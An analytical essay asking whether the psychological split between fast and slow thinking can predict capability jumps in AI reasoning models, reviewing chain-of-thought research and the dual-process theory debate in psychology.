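# Is the fast and slow thinking split a sound basis for forecasting AI capability jumps?

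## The argument from slow thinking to a capability jump

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into fast thinking, which is effortless and intuitive, and slow thinking, which is deliberate, effortful and step-by-step. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the division popular under the labels System 1 and System 2. AI researchers then borrowed it to describe language models, arguing that the models of the early 2020s had only fast thinking. Some of them predicted that once developers added slow thinking, the models would show a capability jump, a rise in measured ability well above the earlier trend.

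### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration of the two kinds of thinking is a puzzle from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005), which used it to test how readily people check their first impulse. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Let x be the price of the ball. The bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. That gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

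Frederick gave this puzzle and two others like it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them got all three wrong, and only 17 percent got all three right. The wrong answer seems to have come first even to people who ended up with the right one. On the answer sheets, Frederick often found a crossed-out 10 next to a 5, and never the reverse. People also did much better on similar problems with no tempting wrong answer, such as one in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents.

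A second example in Frederick's paper, finding the square root of 19163, matters more for the argument about AI. Fast thinking produces a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but it produces no answer at all to this one. A person has to know a procedure and carry it out to get 138.43.

### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths developers set through training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, called a pass, produces one token and uses the same number of layers whether the question is the capital of France or the square root of 19163.

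Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, called the models of the time System 1 thinkers "on the surface" because each pass through a model runs in one direction only, with no short-term memory for checking an assumption or trying another approach. They also noted that each pass takes in all the text so far, including what the model has just written, so a model can get around this limit by using the text as a notepad.

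A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A model that answers the bat-and-ball problem immediately must get from the question to "5 cents" in a pass or two. If it writes out the equation first, each pass covers a smaller step and can build on the earlier ones. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems of Frederick's three types and tested a series of OpenAI's models on them. A late version of GPT-3 got 5 percent right and gave the tempting wrong answer 80 percent of the time. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the model wrote out steps every time. Its score rose to 28 percent, and the tempting answer fell to 29 percent. But much of the algebra was bad, and other kinds of wrong answer rose from 15 to 43 percent.

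Reasoning steps help a model reach an answer only if they come before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two models' replies to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. One model answered "sugar cube" immediately and then defended this line by line. The other went through the lines first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Both wrote plenty of explanation, but the first model had already given its answer, so its explanation could not improve it.

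Inference compute is the computation spent on answering a question rather than training the model. A longer chain of thought uses more of it because each token requires another pass through the model. Search also uses more, because it generates and compares many possible continuations or solutions before choosing one. The simplest form of search is voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the program takes the most common answer. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on a set of competition mathematics problems from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the gain levelled off before 100 attempts (Brown, *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides, 2026). More elaborate methods look ahead along several lines of reasoning and go back when one fails (*Are More Tokens Rational?*, 2026).

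Writing a useful chain of thought is a skill that developers found they could train. They start with a base model, which here means the model before any training for long reasoning. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This is easiest with verifiable tasks, such as sums or programs with tests, where a computer can check the answer. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model R1-Zero write 16 answers to each question during training. According to Brown's slides, accuracy and answer length rose together.

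Such training produces a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in late 2024. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the extra steps help a model break down a complex task, notice its own mistakes and change its approach. Brown says o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) notes that users of current models can often set the reasoning effort themselves, from none to high. One model can therefore answer either immediately or after long reasoning, which used to require different models.

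### The five premises

The argument from slow thinking to a jump needs five premises:

1. Human thinking is of two kinds, one fast and one slow.
2. Some abilities belong to the slow kind alone.
3. A language model that answers at once has only the fast kind.
4. Chain of thought, search and extra inference compute supply the slow kind.
5. The supply arrives suddenly and helps on a broad range of tasks.

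Therefore the capability of AI systems will jump.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave an early version of the argument in his 2019 conference keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, where System 1 stood for the deep learning of the day and System 2 for its future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the fullest version in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he argued that teaching models a "System II outer loop" might be worth as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, said in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that without a reasoning method the cost of training would become prohibitive before AI reached superintelligence.

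They do not all assert the same premises. Bengio expected slow thinking to come from new network designs and training methods, and set no date for it. He therefore asserted a version of premise 4 with a different mechanism, and did not assert premise 5. Aschenbrenner thought that existing models already had most of what they needed.

Premise 1 is a claim about people, and many psychologists now dispute it. Premise 2, exclusivity, matters more than it seems to. If fast thinking, with enough training, can reach every answer that slow thinking can, then bigger models would have made the same gains eventually, and slow thinking only makes them happen sooner. That might still produce a jump, but its size would depend on how much sooner the gains came, and dual-process theory gives no figure for that. If fast thinking can't reach some answers, then adding slow thinking lets models find answers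 that they could not have reached just by growing larger.

The square root is a good example of exclusivity, but the bat and ball puzzle is a poor one because anyone who has seen it before can answer "5 cents" immediately. Similarly, when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning, its score on their problems fell only from 95 to 88 percent. Brown was also unsure of a strict version of premise 2. GPT-4.5, which answers without long reasoning, made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, but Brown told Latent Space that a later model might play it perfectly using System 1 alone.

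Premise 3 rests on an analogy, and writers on AI disagree about how to apply it. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, classes GPT-4o and similar models as System 1 because they rely on fast rules of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a direct answer as fast thinking and step-by-step methods as slow. But Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token after another, and reserves "System 1" for programs that return a decision in one pass or a few. All three describe the same sort of software. If either label can fit it, premise 3 needs firmer support than resemblance, and the obvious candidate is the fixed number of layers in a single pass.

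Aschenbrenner supported premise 4 with a comparison to people. Someone who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and would do far better with a scratchpad. Few would dispute that about people, but experiments have to settle whether written steps help a model in the same way.

Premise 5 is the most demanding. Aschenbrenner expected a sudden jump because the ability was mostly unused. He estimated that in 2024 a model could keep a chain of thought coherent for hundreds of tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes' thought. At the same rate, a 40-hour working week comes to 240,000 tokens and several months' work comes to millions, about 10,000 times what models could manage. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to let models use the whole range. However, the conversion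 into human working time is only an illustration. It assumes that a model's millionth token is as useful as its hundredth, but *Situational Awareness* itself reports that models of the time lost coherence or got stuck when they wrote at length.

Premise 5 also requires breadth, and Brown had reservations about that. If a model without web access hasn't memorized a person's date of birth, thinking longer will yield an educated guess at best. Brown added that extra thinking helps only when the underlying model is good enough, and that it would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, a model from 2019. A forecaster who knows that models lack slow thinking therefore still doesn't know when adding it will start to help, because the same technique can be worthless on one model and valuable on a stronger one.

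### The same premises and the opposite forecast

Sceptics started from premises 1 to 3 and concluded that language models would stall. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described a language model as a "pseudo System 1", a giant, unreliable memory that completes patterns. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues thought such models were unlikely to acquire System 2 competence by themselves. *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) similarly described the models as good at quick, pattern-based decisions but struggling when they had to chain several pieces of information together.

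François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, was equally doubtful about language models' prospects. In an August 2024 keynote, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that they could not grow into artificial general intelligence and that their apparent progress on weak points came from superficial and brittle fixes.

These findings did not show that machines were incapable of slow thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues wanted the language model to propose plans and a separate program, called a verifier, to accept or reject them using sound rules. Machines improved on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be new to whoever attempts them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score had risen from 33 to 55.5 percent within the year. The paper attributed the rise to several new techniques, including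 program synthesis, in which a neural network guides the construction of a program that solves the puzzle.

The two camps diverge at premise 4. The optimists held that a model's own written steps, with some training, would amount to slow thinking, while Kambhampati and colleagues held that they would not and that something had to be added from outside. This is a problem for the split as a forecasting tool, because the psychology and the comparison between a single pass and fast thinking fit a jump and a stall equally well. The outcome depends on premises 4 and 5, which are engineering claims that a forecaster could argue for or against without using dual-process theory.

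### What would make the split a sound basis

The split could still be a sound basis for forecasting in two ways. One is if all five of its premises hold. A forecaster with good evidence for all of them would have an explanation of why a jump should come, which a trend line does not provide. This standard is demanding because the premises must all be true. Someone who was 80 percent sure of each, and treated them as independent, should be only 33 percent sure of all five. A false premise would remove this reason to expect a jump, but would not rule one out.

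The split could also be a sound basis for forecasting if it predicted better than rival methods, even if some of its premises are false. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system for centuries to predict the positions of the planets, although it wrongly put the earth at the centre of the heavens. A loose analogy with human thought could be similarly useful if it helped forecasters notice a missing ability before anything else did.

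The main alternative to forecasting from the split is extrapolation, which extends the past relation between computing power and test scores. Aschenbrenner relied on extrapolation for most of *Situational Awareness*, adding up orders of magnitude of computing power and of efficiency gains. He then included slow thinking as one of several further improvements of a kind he called the hardest to quantify. The two methods can be compared fairly only if the forecast from the split could have turned out wrong. That requires a date, a size for the jump and a list of the tasks that should improve, all recorded before the models appeared. The claim "Language models lack System 2" has none of these. In his 2019 keynote, Bengio named the tasks, including reasoning and planning, but gave neither a date nor a size. Aschenbrenner came closer, giving a rough size and a horizon of 2027.

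## Whether human thinking comes in two kinds

Premise 1 is ambiguous because psychologists use the terms "fast" and "slow" thinking to make three different claims. The strongest is that the brain contains two systems, an old one much like those of other animals and a newer one that is distinctively human. A more modest claim is that people have two types of mental process, which work differently but may each involve many parts of the brain. The weakest is that thinking varies continuously from quick and casual to slow and careful.

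Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading defenders of dual-process theory, defend a distinction between types of process. Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for the two sides of about a dozen theories, but both later stopped using them. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) explains that the labels wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. Fast thinking in particular is a mixture that includes some emotional responses, learned associations, and skills practised until they need no attention.

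Evans and Stanovich also accept that there is a scale, but they place it within slow thinking. Someone consciously working through a rule can do so with more or less care, depending partly on personality and culture. They call these differences modes, so they don't think evidence that people deliberate to varying degrees counts against there being two types of thinking.

### What defines each type

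Slow thinking, in their definition, needs working memory, the small mental store that holds information while a person uses it. Slow thinking also lets people consider hypothetical situations without confusing them with what they believe, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. A person needs both working memory and decoupling to test the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem by supposing that it is right. Fast thinking needs little working memory and is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without higher-level control.

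Evans and Stanovich treat the other features on the usual lists as correlates, which often accompany one type but don't define it. The main ones are:

| Feature | Type 1 (fast) | Type 2 (slow) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Not required | Required | Defining |
| Control | Autonomous | Decoupling, mental simulation | Defining |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Correlate |
| Awareness | Unconscious | Conscious | Correlate |
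| Order of work | Parallel | One step at a time | Correlate |
| Quality of answers | Biased | Correct | Correlate |
| Link with cognitive ability | None | Positive | Correlate |

Several of the correlates follow from the limits of working memory. Slow thinking has to proceed step by step because working memory holds so little. This takes time, and people with more capacity do it better. But the correlates don't always hold. Fast thinking usually gives good answers where long practice has taught people which cues to trust. It does badly where the cues mislead, or where someone has arranged them to exploit quick judgments, as advertisers and supermarkets do. Slow thinking can go wrong too. Evans also calls it a fallacy to infer that a quick answer came from fast thinking, so speed is not part of the definition, even though it gave the split its popular name.

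Evans and Stanovich think fast thinking supplies a default answer, which stands unless the person intervenes with slow thinking. Whether people intervene depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who feel confident in that answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both types of thinking run at the same time and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that fast thinking would then have to wait for slow thinking to finish, and that working memory is too limited to use on every question. The crossed-out 10s on Frederick's answer sheets fit the idea of a default, but they also fit a single process that makes a first guess and then improves it.

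### The evidence for two types

Much of the evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants accepted this argument as valid in 71 percent of responses: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would also hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Participants accepted an equally invalid argument, which concluded that some millionaires are not rich, in only 10 percent of responses. Logic also mattered, since they accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion in 89 percent of responses and a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion in 56 percent.

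These results show that belief and logic both influence people's answers, but both influences can act on a single process. Evans and Stanovich concede this, and rely on experiments that try to disrupt slow thinking while leaving fast thinking alone. When people had to answer under time pressure or while holding something else in working memory, their logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief rose. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the task had merely become harder, people should have guessed at random, and both influences could have faded.

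That rules out random guessing but leaves open a single process that varies by degree. Suppose one quantity, effort, determines how far people rely on logic rather than belief. Reducing effort would then lower logical accuracy and raise belief bias together, as the experiments found.

Brain imaging gives some support to a difference in kind. In the studies that Evans and Stanovich review, the anterior cingulate cortex became active when belief and logic conflicted, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex became active when people overcame their beliefs. They also cite the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who argued that if deliberate thought were just more of the same process, the same regions should become more active. In the studies he reviewed, different regions became active instead. But another imaging study, *Do Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Rely On Two Distinct Neural Systems?*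 (Mega, Gigerenzer and Volz, 2015), reported results from judgments about faces that contradicted the predictions of two-system theories. Even a clear difference in brain activity wouldn't settle which of the listed features belong together.

Differences between people provide a more specific test. If a problem requires working memory, people with higher cognitive ability should do better on it, but only when they are trying to reason logically. Evans and colleagues found in 2010 that higher-ability participants suppressed their belief bias only if they were instructed to draw necessary conclusions. Ability should also stop mattering when people can find the answer through fast thinking. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only about 10 percent get the abstract version right,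 and those with higher ability do better. This advantage largely disappears when certain realistic contents replace the letters and numbers.

These predictions were correct. Their success is good evidence that some problems need working memory and others don't, but weaker evidence for two types of process, since a single process could also need more working memory for some problems than for others.

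### Feature lists and a single process

In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul criticized the lists of opposites that many two-system theories rely on. They argued that features such as speed and effort vary continuously, that the features on each side do not reliably occur together, and that nobody had shown that the two systems can operate independently. In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), Kruglanski and Gigerenzer took up these points and added that no one had seriously tried to set cutoffs. Without a cutoff for "fast" and a statement of which features must go together, a theorist can assign an awkward case to either system after the fact, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

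Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six features with two values each allow 64 combinations. If the features always went together, only two of these would ever occur: one with all the fast values and one with all the slow values. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theory in psychology could meet so strict a standard, and that none of the theorists being criticized had proposed it. They argued that two types require only one feature that sharply separates them. This is a fair defense of their own theory, but it means giving up most of the list of features that made the split popular.

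Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose instead that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from a single process of following rules. They define a rule as any mental link of the form "if these cues, then this judgment", whether or not the person is aware of it. Their best example is a rule that people use both intuitively and deliberately. To catch a high ball, players fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. They do this without thinking about it. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately to avoid collisions, and must change course if another boat stays at a constant angle.

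Experiments on persuasion support a similar conclusion. People often use the rule "if an expert says so, it is correct", which psychologists usually class as a quick shortcut. When experimenters described a speaker's expertise in a single line, people relied on the rule mainly if they had little attention or motivation to spare. When people had to find the same information in a long curriculum vitae, they relied on the rule mainly if they had plenty of both. The effort therefore depended on how hard the rule was to apply in that setting, rather than on the type of rule.

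More effort also doesn't always produce better judgments. Across 20 studies, counting the cues in favour of each option predicted outcomes more accurately on average than multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each cue from past data. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer conclude that accuracy depends on how well a rule fits its environment.

Evans and Stanovich accept that both types of thinking follow rules in this broad sense. They correctly reply that two quite different mechanisms can both follow rules, so the shared description doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. The examples of the sailors and ball players refute a theory that divides thinking into rules and associations, but Evans and Stanovich divide it by its use of working memory, and a sailor who consciously checks an angle may be using working memory when a ball player is not. The persuasion experiments are harder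 to dismiss, because they suggest that the demand on working memory can rise gradually as a rule becomes harder to apply. To defend two types, one has to show that something else changes as the rule becomes harder.

### The pianist's fingers

In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued against alignment, the claim that the features used to sort mental processes into two types occur together. They considered four features: whether a process is conscious, whether it is intentional, whether a person can control it, and whether it is efficient, meaning that it needs little attention. They argued that no one had shown these features to correlate, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features are themselves incoherent. They concluded that psychologists should abandon the division into two types, and defended their argument later that year in *The Insidious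 Number Two*.

A concert pianist's playing has features of both fast and slow thinking. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer mention that a novice has to attend closely to the rules of music, while an accomplished pianist may follow the same rules with little awareness. The accomplished pianist plays intentionally and can stop at any time, as in slow thinking, but doesn't consciously choose each finger and has attention left over for other things, as in fast thinking. Making the process more conscious does not necessarily improve it. When experimenters told experienced golfers to attend to the movements in their swing, the golfers played worse, although the same instruction helped novices.

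Evans and Stanovich have an answer, since they class any skill practised until it is automatic as Type 1. A pianist's decision to play a piece may need working memory, but the finger movements do not. The case fits less well with their narrower definition, which says that a Type 1 process must run whenever its trigger appears, because a pianist's fingers do not start playing at the sight of a keyboard. One could reply that the intention to play is part of the trigger. But then an autonomous process can depend on a deliberate choice, and autonomy no longer separates the two types so clearly.

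Five psychologists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They said the attack targeted assumptions that contemporary theorists had already rejected. They argued that dual-process theory does not require a whole set of features to occur together and could rest on a single dichotomy. They also complained that Melnikoff and Bargh had criticised a class of theories without showing that any particular theory contained the mistake.

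In their rejoinder, Melnikoff and Bargh doubted that many other dual-process theorists agreed. They quoted passages in which four of the five had described Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding, usually contrasting them with slow and effortful Type 2 processes. One passage came from an article De Neys had co-written the year before. They also argued that if the defining feature correlates with nothing else, the theory makes no predictions and so is not a theory.

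The quotations are embarrassing, but the second argument goes too far. Pennycook and colleagues said that the theory does not need the features to occur together, but they did not say that the defining feature correlates with nothing. Evans and Stanovich predict correlations, for instance between working memory and success on abstract problems, and they name conditions in which those correlations should disappear. But each prediction needs its own evidence. Showing that a process uses working memory does not show that it is also slow, conscious or accurate.

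### Testing how many processes the data require

The dispute was still open in 2026. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested it by asking 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' predictions and how often each expert had been right. Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time.

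They then compared several models of how people reach such decisions. One was a network in which each expert and each stock is a node, and activation spreads back and forth between nodes until the network settles. The stock with the higher activation is then chosen. The network's settling time predicts how long a person will take, and the difference in activation between the two stocks predicts how confident the person will feel. The other models were step-by-step rules: follow the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other, count the favourable predictions, or add them up with more weight on the more reliable experts. If deliberation is a different kind of process, people who deliberate should shift towards such rules, and the network should fit them less well.

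The people who deliberated took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, against 5.6 seconds for the intuitive group. They also chose slightly better, matching the best statistical answer 91 percent of the time rather than 87 percent. But the network fit them no worse. With its settings adjusted to each person, it matched 95 percent of their choices, compared with 91 percent in the intuitive group. Across both groups, a version of the network gave the best account of 59 percent of participants.

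The weighted-sum rule best fitted 33 percent of the deliberate group and 24 percent of the intuitive group, a hint of the shift that a two-process theory predicts. The overall mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

The experiment shows that people can take two-thirds longer over a decision, and feel they are deliberating, without any clear change in the kind of process they use. It is a less direct test of Evans and Stanovich's theory, because all the information was on the screen and the choices gave people little reason to imagine situations that differed from what they believed. The intuitive group also had more than five seconds per choice, which is long enough for some deliberation. Forst and Glöckner say their results do not rule out distinct processes.

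A more general test is state-trace analysis, which does not require a detailed model of the process. Researchers plot one measure of performance against another, such as logical accuracy against belief bias, with one point for each experimental condition. Suppose a single quantity, such as effort, drives both measures, and more effort always raises accuracy and lowers belief bias. The points should then lie on one falling curve, whether experimenters changed effort through time pressure, instructions or a memory load. If the points depart from any such curve by more than chance would explain, one quantity is not enough to account for both measures.

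Finding that accuracy falls while belief bias rises therefore doesn't show that more than one quantity is at work, because the two measures could still lie on a single falling curve. Even a clear departure from the curve would show only that there are at least two quantities, and one process can have two settings. In a model where people gather evidence until they have enough, for example, one setting could be how much evidence they require and another how much weight they give to reliable sources. Counting quantities can refute the simplest one-process theories, but it cannot by itself establish two kinds of thinking.

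Some dual-process researchers, including De Neys, now study what makes people start deliberating and whether fast thinking can reach the same answers as slow thinking. Their experiments are relevant to premise 2.

### A missing part or a dial

A forecaster needs to know which version of premise 1 is true. If human thinking relied on two separate systems, a machine with only the fast one would lack a whole component, and adding it could produce a sudden gain. The labels System 1 and System 2 suggest this version, but Evans and Stanovich themselves discourage it.

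Their own version still allows for a missing part, and describes it more precisely. A machine would need a working memory and some way to explore suppositions without treating them as facts. Taking longer would not be enough, and might not be necessary, since people are slow partly because their working memory holds so little. A forecaster could look for these abilities, but the theory doesn't predict how much a machine would gain from having them.

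If fast and slow thinking differ only in degree, an AI system that does one already has the process needed for the other. The natural forecast is then that performance changes with how much thinking the system does, perhaps with diminishing returns. Performance could still jump if developers increased that amount a lot in a short time, but the reason to expect this would come from their plans and budgets, not from psychology. On Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account, the gains should also vary from task to task, and a simple rule may do better than a laborious one on some tasks.

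The evidence does not yet settle whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind or in degree. It does strongly suggest that their features don't come in two fixed sets, so a forecaster who expects slow thinking to bring accuracy, awareness and logical rigour together is relying on the weakest form of premise 1. The narrower claim about working memory and hypothetical thought is still defensible, and it is the only well-supported version that would give forecasters a reason to look for a missing part.

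## Whether slow thinking reaches answers that fast thinking cannot

Premise 2 is that slow thinking can reach some answers that fast thinking cannot. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) argues that there is no solid evidence for this assumption, which it calls exclusivity, even on the problems psychologists have traditionally used to support it.

Exclusivity applies to problems where a tempting answer conflicts with a rule, such as one of logic or probability. Fast thinking can still answer other questions correctly, such as whether 9 is more than 1. In De Neys's example, a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100 marbles, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize, so the chance of winning is 10 percent with the small tray and 9 percent with the large one. People often choose the large tray because nine red marbles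 look better than one. If exclusivity is true, people will choose the small tray only if they stop to compare the proportions or guess.

### Evidence from deadlines and memory loads

If an answer requires slow thinking, people who give it should take longer and tend to have higher cognitive ability. They should give it less often when they are rushed or have to remember something else at the same time. Early studies found all these patterns in logical puzzles, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money.

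Later studies often found smaller effects or none. De Neys cites a 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, one of the largest on reasoning errors. It found that limiting people's deliberation lowered their accuracy across many classic problems from 62 to 52 percent. A 2019 review of research on sharing, by David Rand, found that such limits increased generous choices by only 3.1 percent on average.

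The findings on moral dilemmas are mixed. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) describes an early experiment with 82 people, in which a distracting task did not change how often they chose to sacrifice one person to save several. The task slowed that choice by three-quarters of a second. Most later studies found that distraction made the choice less common.

These results suggest that slow thinking helps, but they don't show that it is necessary for reaching any answer. If it were, blocking slow thinking should leave almost no correct answers apart from lucky guesses. In the study by Lawson and colleagues, about five-sixths of the correct answers remained.

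The older experiments also recorded only one answer per problem. Someone who answers correctly after ten seconds may have corrected a mistake, or may never have made one. The crossed-out answers of "10 cents" on Frederick's answer sheets suggest that some people corrected themselves, but Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that Frederick did not report exactly how common these were.

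### Asking twice

The two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, records a first answer and a final one. In the strictest form that Bago and De Neys used, participants memorize a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid. A problem then appears, and they have three seconds to choose an answer while remembering the dots. Afterwards they see the same problem and can take as long as they like. Bago and De Neys chose three seconds because people in a separate test needed almost that long just to read a problem and click on an option.

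They ran four experiments with 419 people in total. The first only told people to answer quickly, the second added the deadline, the third replaced the deadline with the dots, and the fourth used both. One type of problem described a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and said that a person drawn from it at random was strong. Participants had to say which occupation was more likely. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers strongly favour an engineer. The other type asked whether an argument was valid when its logic conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. Averaged over the four experiments, the answers were as follows:

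| First answer | Final answer | Engineers and boxers | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8 percent on the first type of problem and 87.6 percent on the second had been correct from the start. The deadline and the dots did not make people less likely to be right both times. Extra time raised accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on the first type and 2 on the second. But people were most often wrong both times, so good intuitions were far from universal.

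Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky, since each problem had only two options. Control problems, in which the tempting answer was also correct, give a rough estimate of how many. People's first answers to these were wrong about 8 percent of the time on the engineers-and-boxers type and 23 percent of the time on the arguments. If those errors came from guessing, and people guessed equally often on the main problems, luck would explain about 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers on the engineers-and-boxers type, and 23 of the 46 on the arguments. The evidence from the arguments is therefore weaker than the 87.6 percent suggests. Bago and De Neys also found that people tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next, which they would not if they were only guessing.

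Puzzles without multiple-choice options largely avoid this difficulty. In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) asked people to find a word that combines with three others, such as "bank" for "river", "note" and "account". In two experiments with 100 people each, accuracy rose from about 49 percent at first to about 66 percent after deliberation. On average, 72.7 percent of a participant's correct final answers had been correct from the start in the first experiment, and 71.4 percent in the second.

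The deadline in the first experiment was eight seconds, which leaves time for some deliberation. In the second, Beucler and De Neys cut it to six seconds, used a harder dot pattern, and got almost the same result. They discarded 37 percent of the second experiment's trials because people missed the deadline or forgot the pattern. When they counted missed deadlines as wrong answers instead, the share of correct intuitions fell only slightly.

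Difficulty mattered much more. On the hardest tenth of the puzzles, only 30 to 34 percent of the correct final answers had been correct at first. People were more likely to be right at first when the solution was close in meaning to the three given words, but closeness did not predict whether they corrected a wrong first answer. This suggests that quick solutions came from associations in memory, which helped less when the words were only distantly related.

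### Better intuitions or better corrections

People with higher cognitive ability do better on reasoning puzzles. Dual-process theorists traditionally said this was because such people were better at correcting their intuitions. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook, Evans et al., 2018) tested whether their intuitions were better to begin with.

Their method resembled the Stroop task, in which people try to name the ink colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. They told 112 students to judge some arguments by logic and others by whether the conclusion was believable. In a second experiment, 224 people judged problems like the one about engineers and boxers, using either the numbers or the stereotype. If logic always came later than belief, it should not have interfered with judgments of belief. But when the two conflicted, high-ability participants did better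 at following logic or the numbers than at following belief. Low-ability participants showed the opposite pattern. The result was the same for the half of the participants in the second experiment who had a strict deadline.

Unlike these experiments, two studies by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) measured how often people corrected a first answer, using the two-response method. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with giving correct intuitive answers and only 0.22 with correcting wrong ones, so it accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the first measure and 5 percent in the second. The correlations don't show how people with higher ability acquired their intuitions. These people may, for example, have learned the rules of logic and probability more thoroughly at school.

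De Neys says that by 2019 Stanovich and Evans had both dropped exclusivity, the claim that only slow thinking can reach certain answers, from their theories. Stanovich says he dropped it much earlier, which De Neys disputes.

### The switch problem

De Neys also makes a conceptual argument against exclusivity. Slow thinking takes effort, so people can't use it on everything, and something has to prompt them to start. Sometimes the prompt is outside feedback, or the lack of any answer that comes to mind. It is harder to explain what prompts them in cases like the marble problem, where a wrong answer comes easily and nobody objects to it.

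Many dual-process theories hold that slow thinking monitors fast thinking and takes over when their answers conflict. But there is no conflict to detect until slow thinking has produced an answer, so it would already have to be running. De Neys argues that the usual fixes fail. If a light, effortless form of deliberation could detect the conflict, it would already have the right answer, and nobody would need to think hard. A separate monitoring system would also need slow thinking's answer for comparison. Sloman proposed that both kinds of thinking run all the time, but this faces the objections that Evans and Stanovich raised.

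His solution is that fast thinking can produce both answers. The numbers of red marbles suggest the large tray and the proportions suggest the small one. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, written I₁ and I₂, and the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls back below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If the two intuitions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3 and the person takes the large tray without further thought. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.7, U is 0.8 and the person starts to deliberate. If nothing comes to mind, both strengths are 0, so U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

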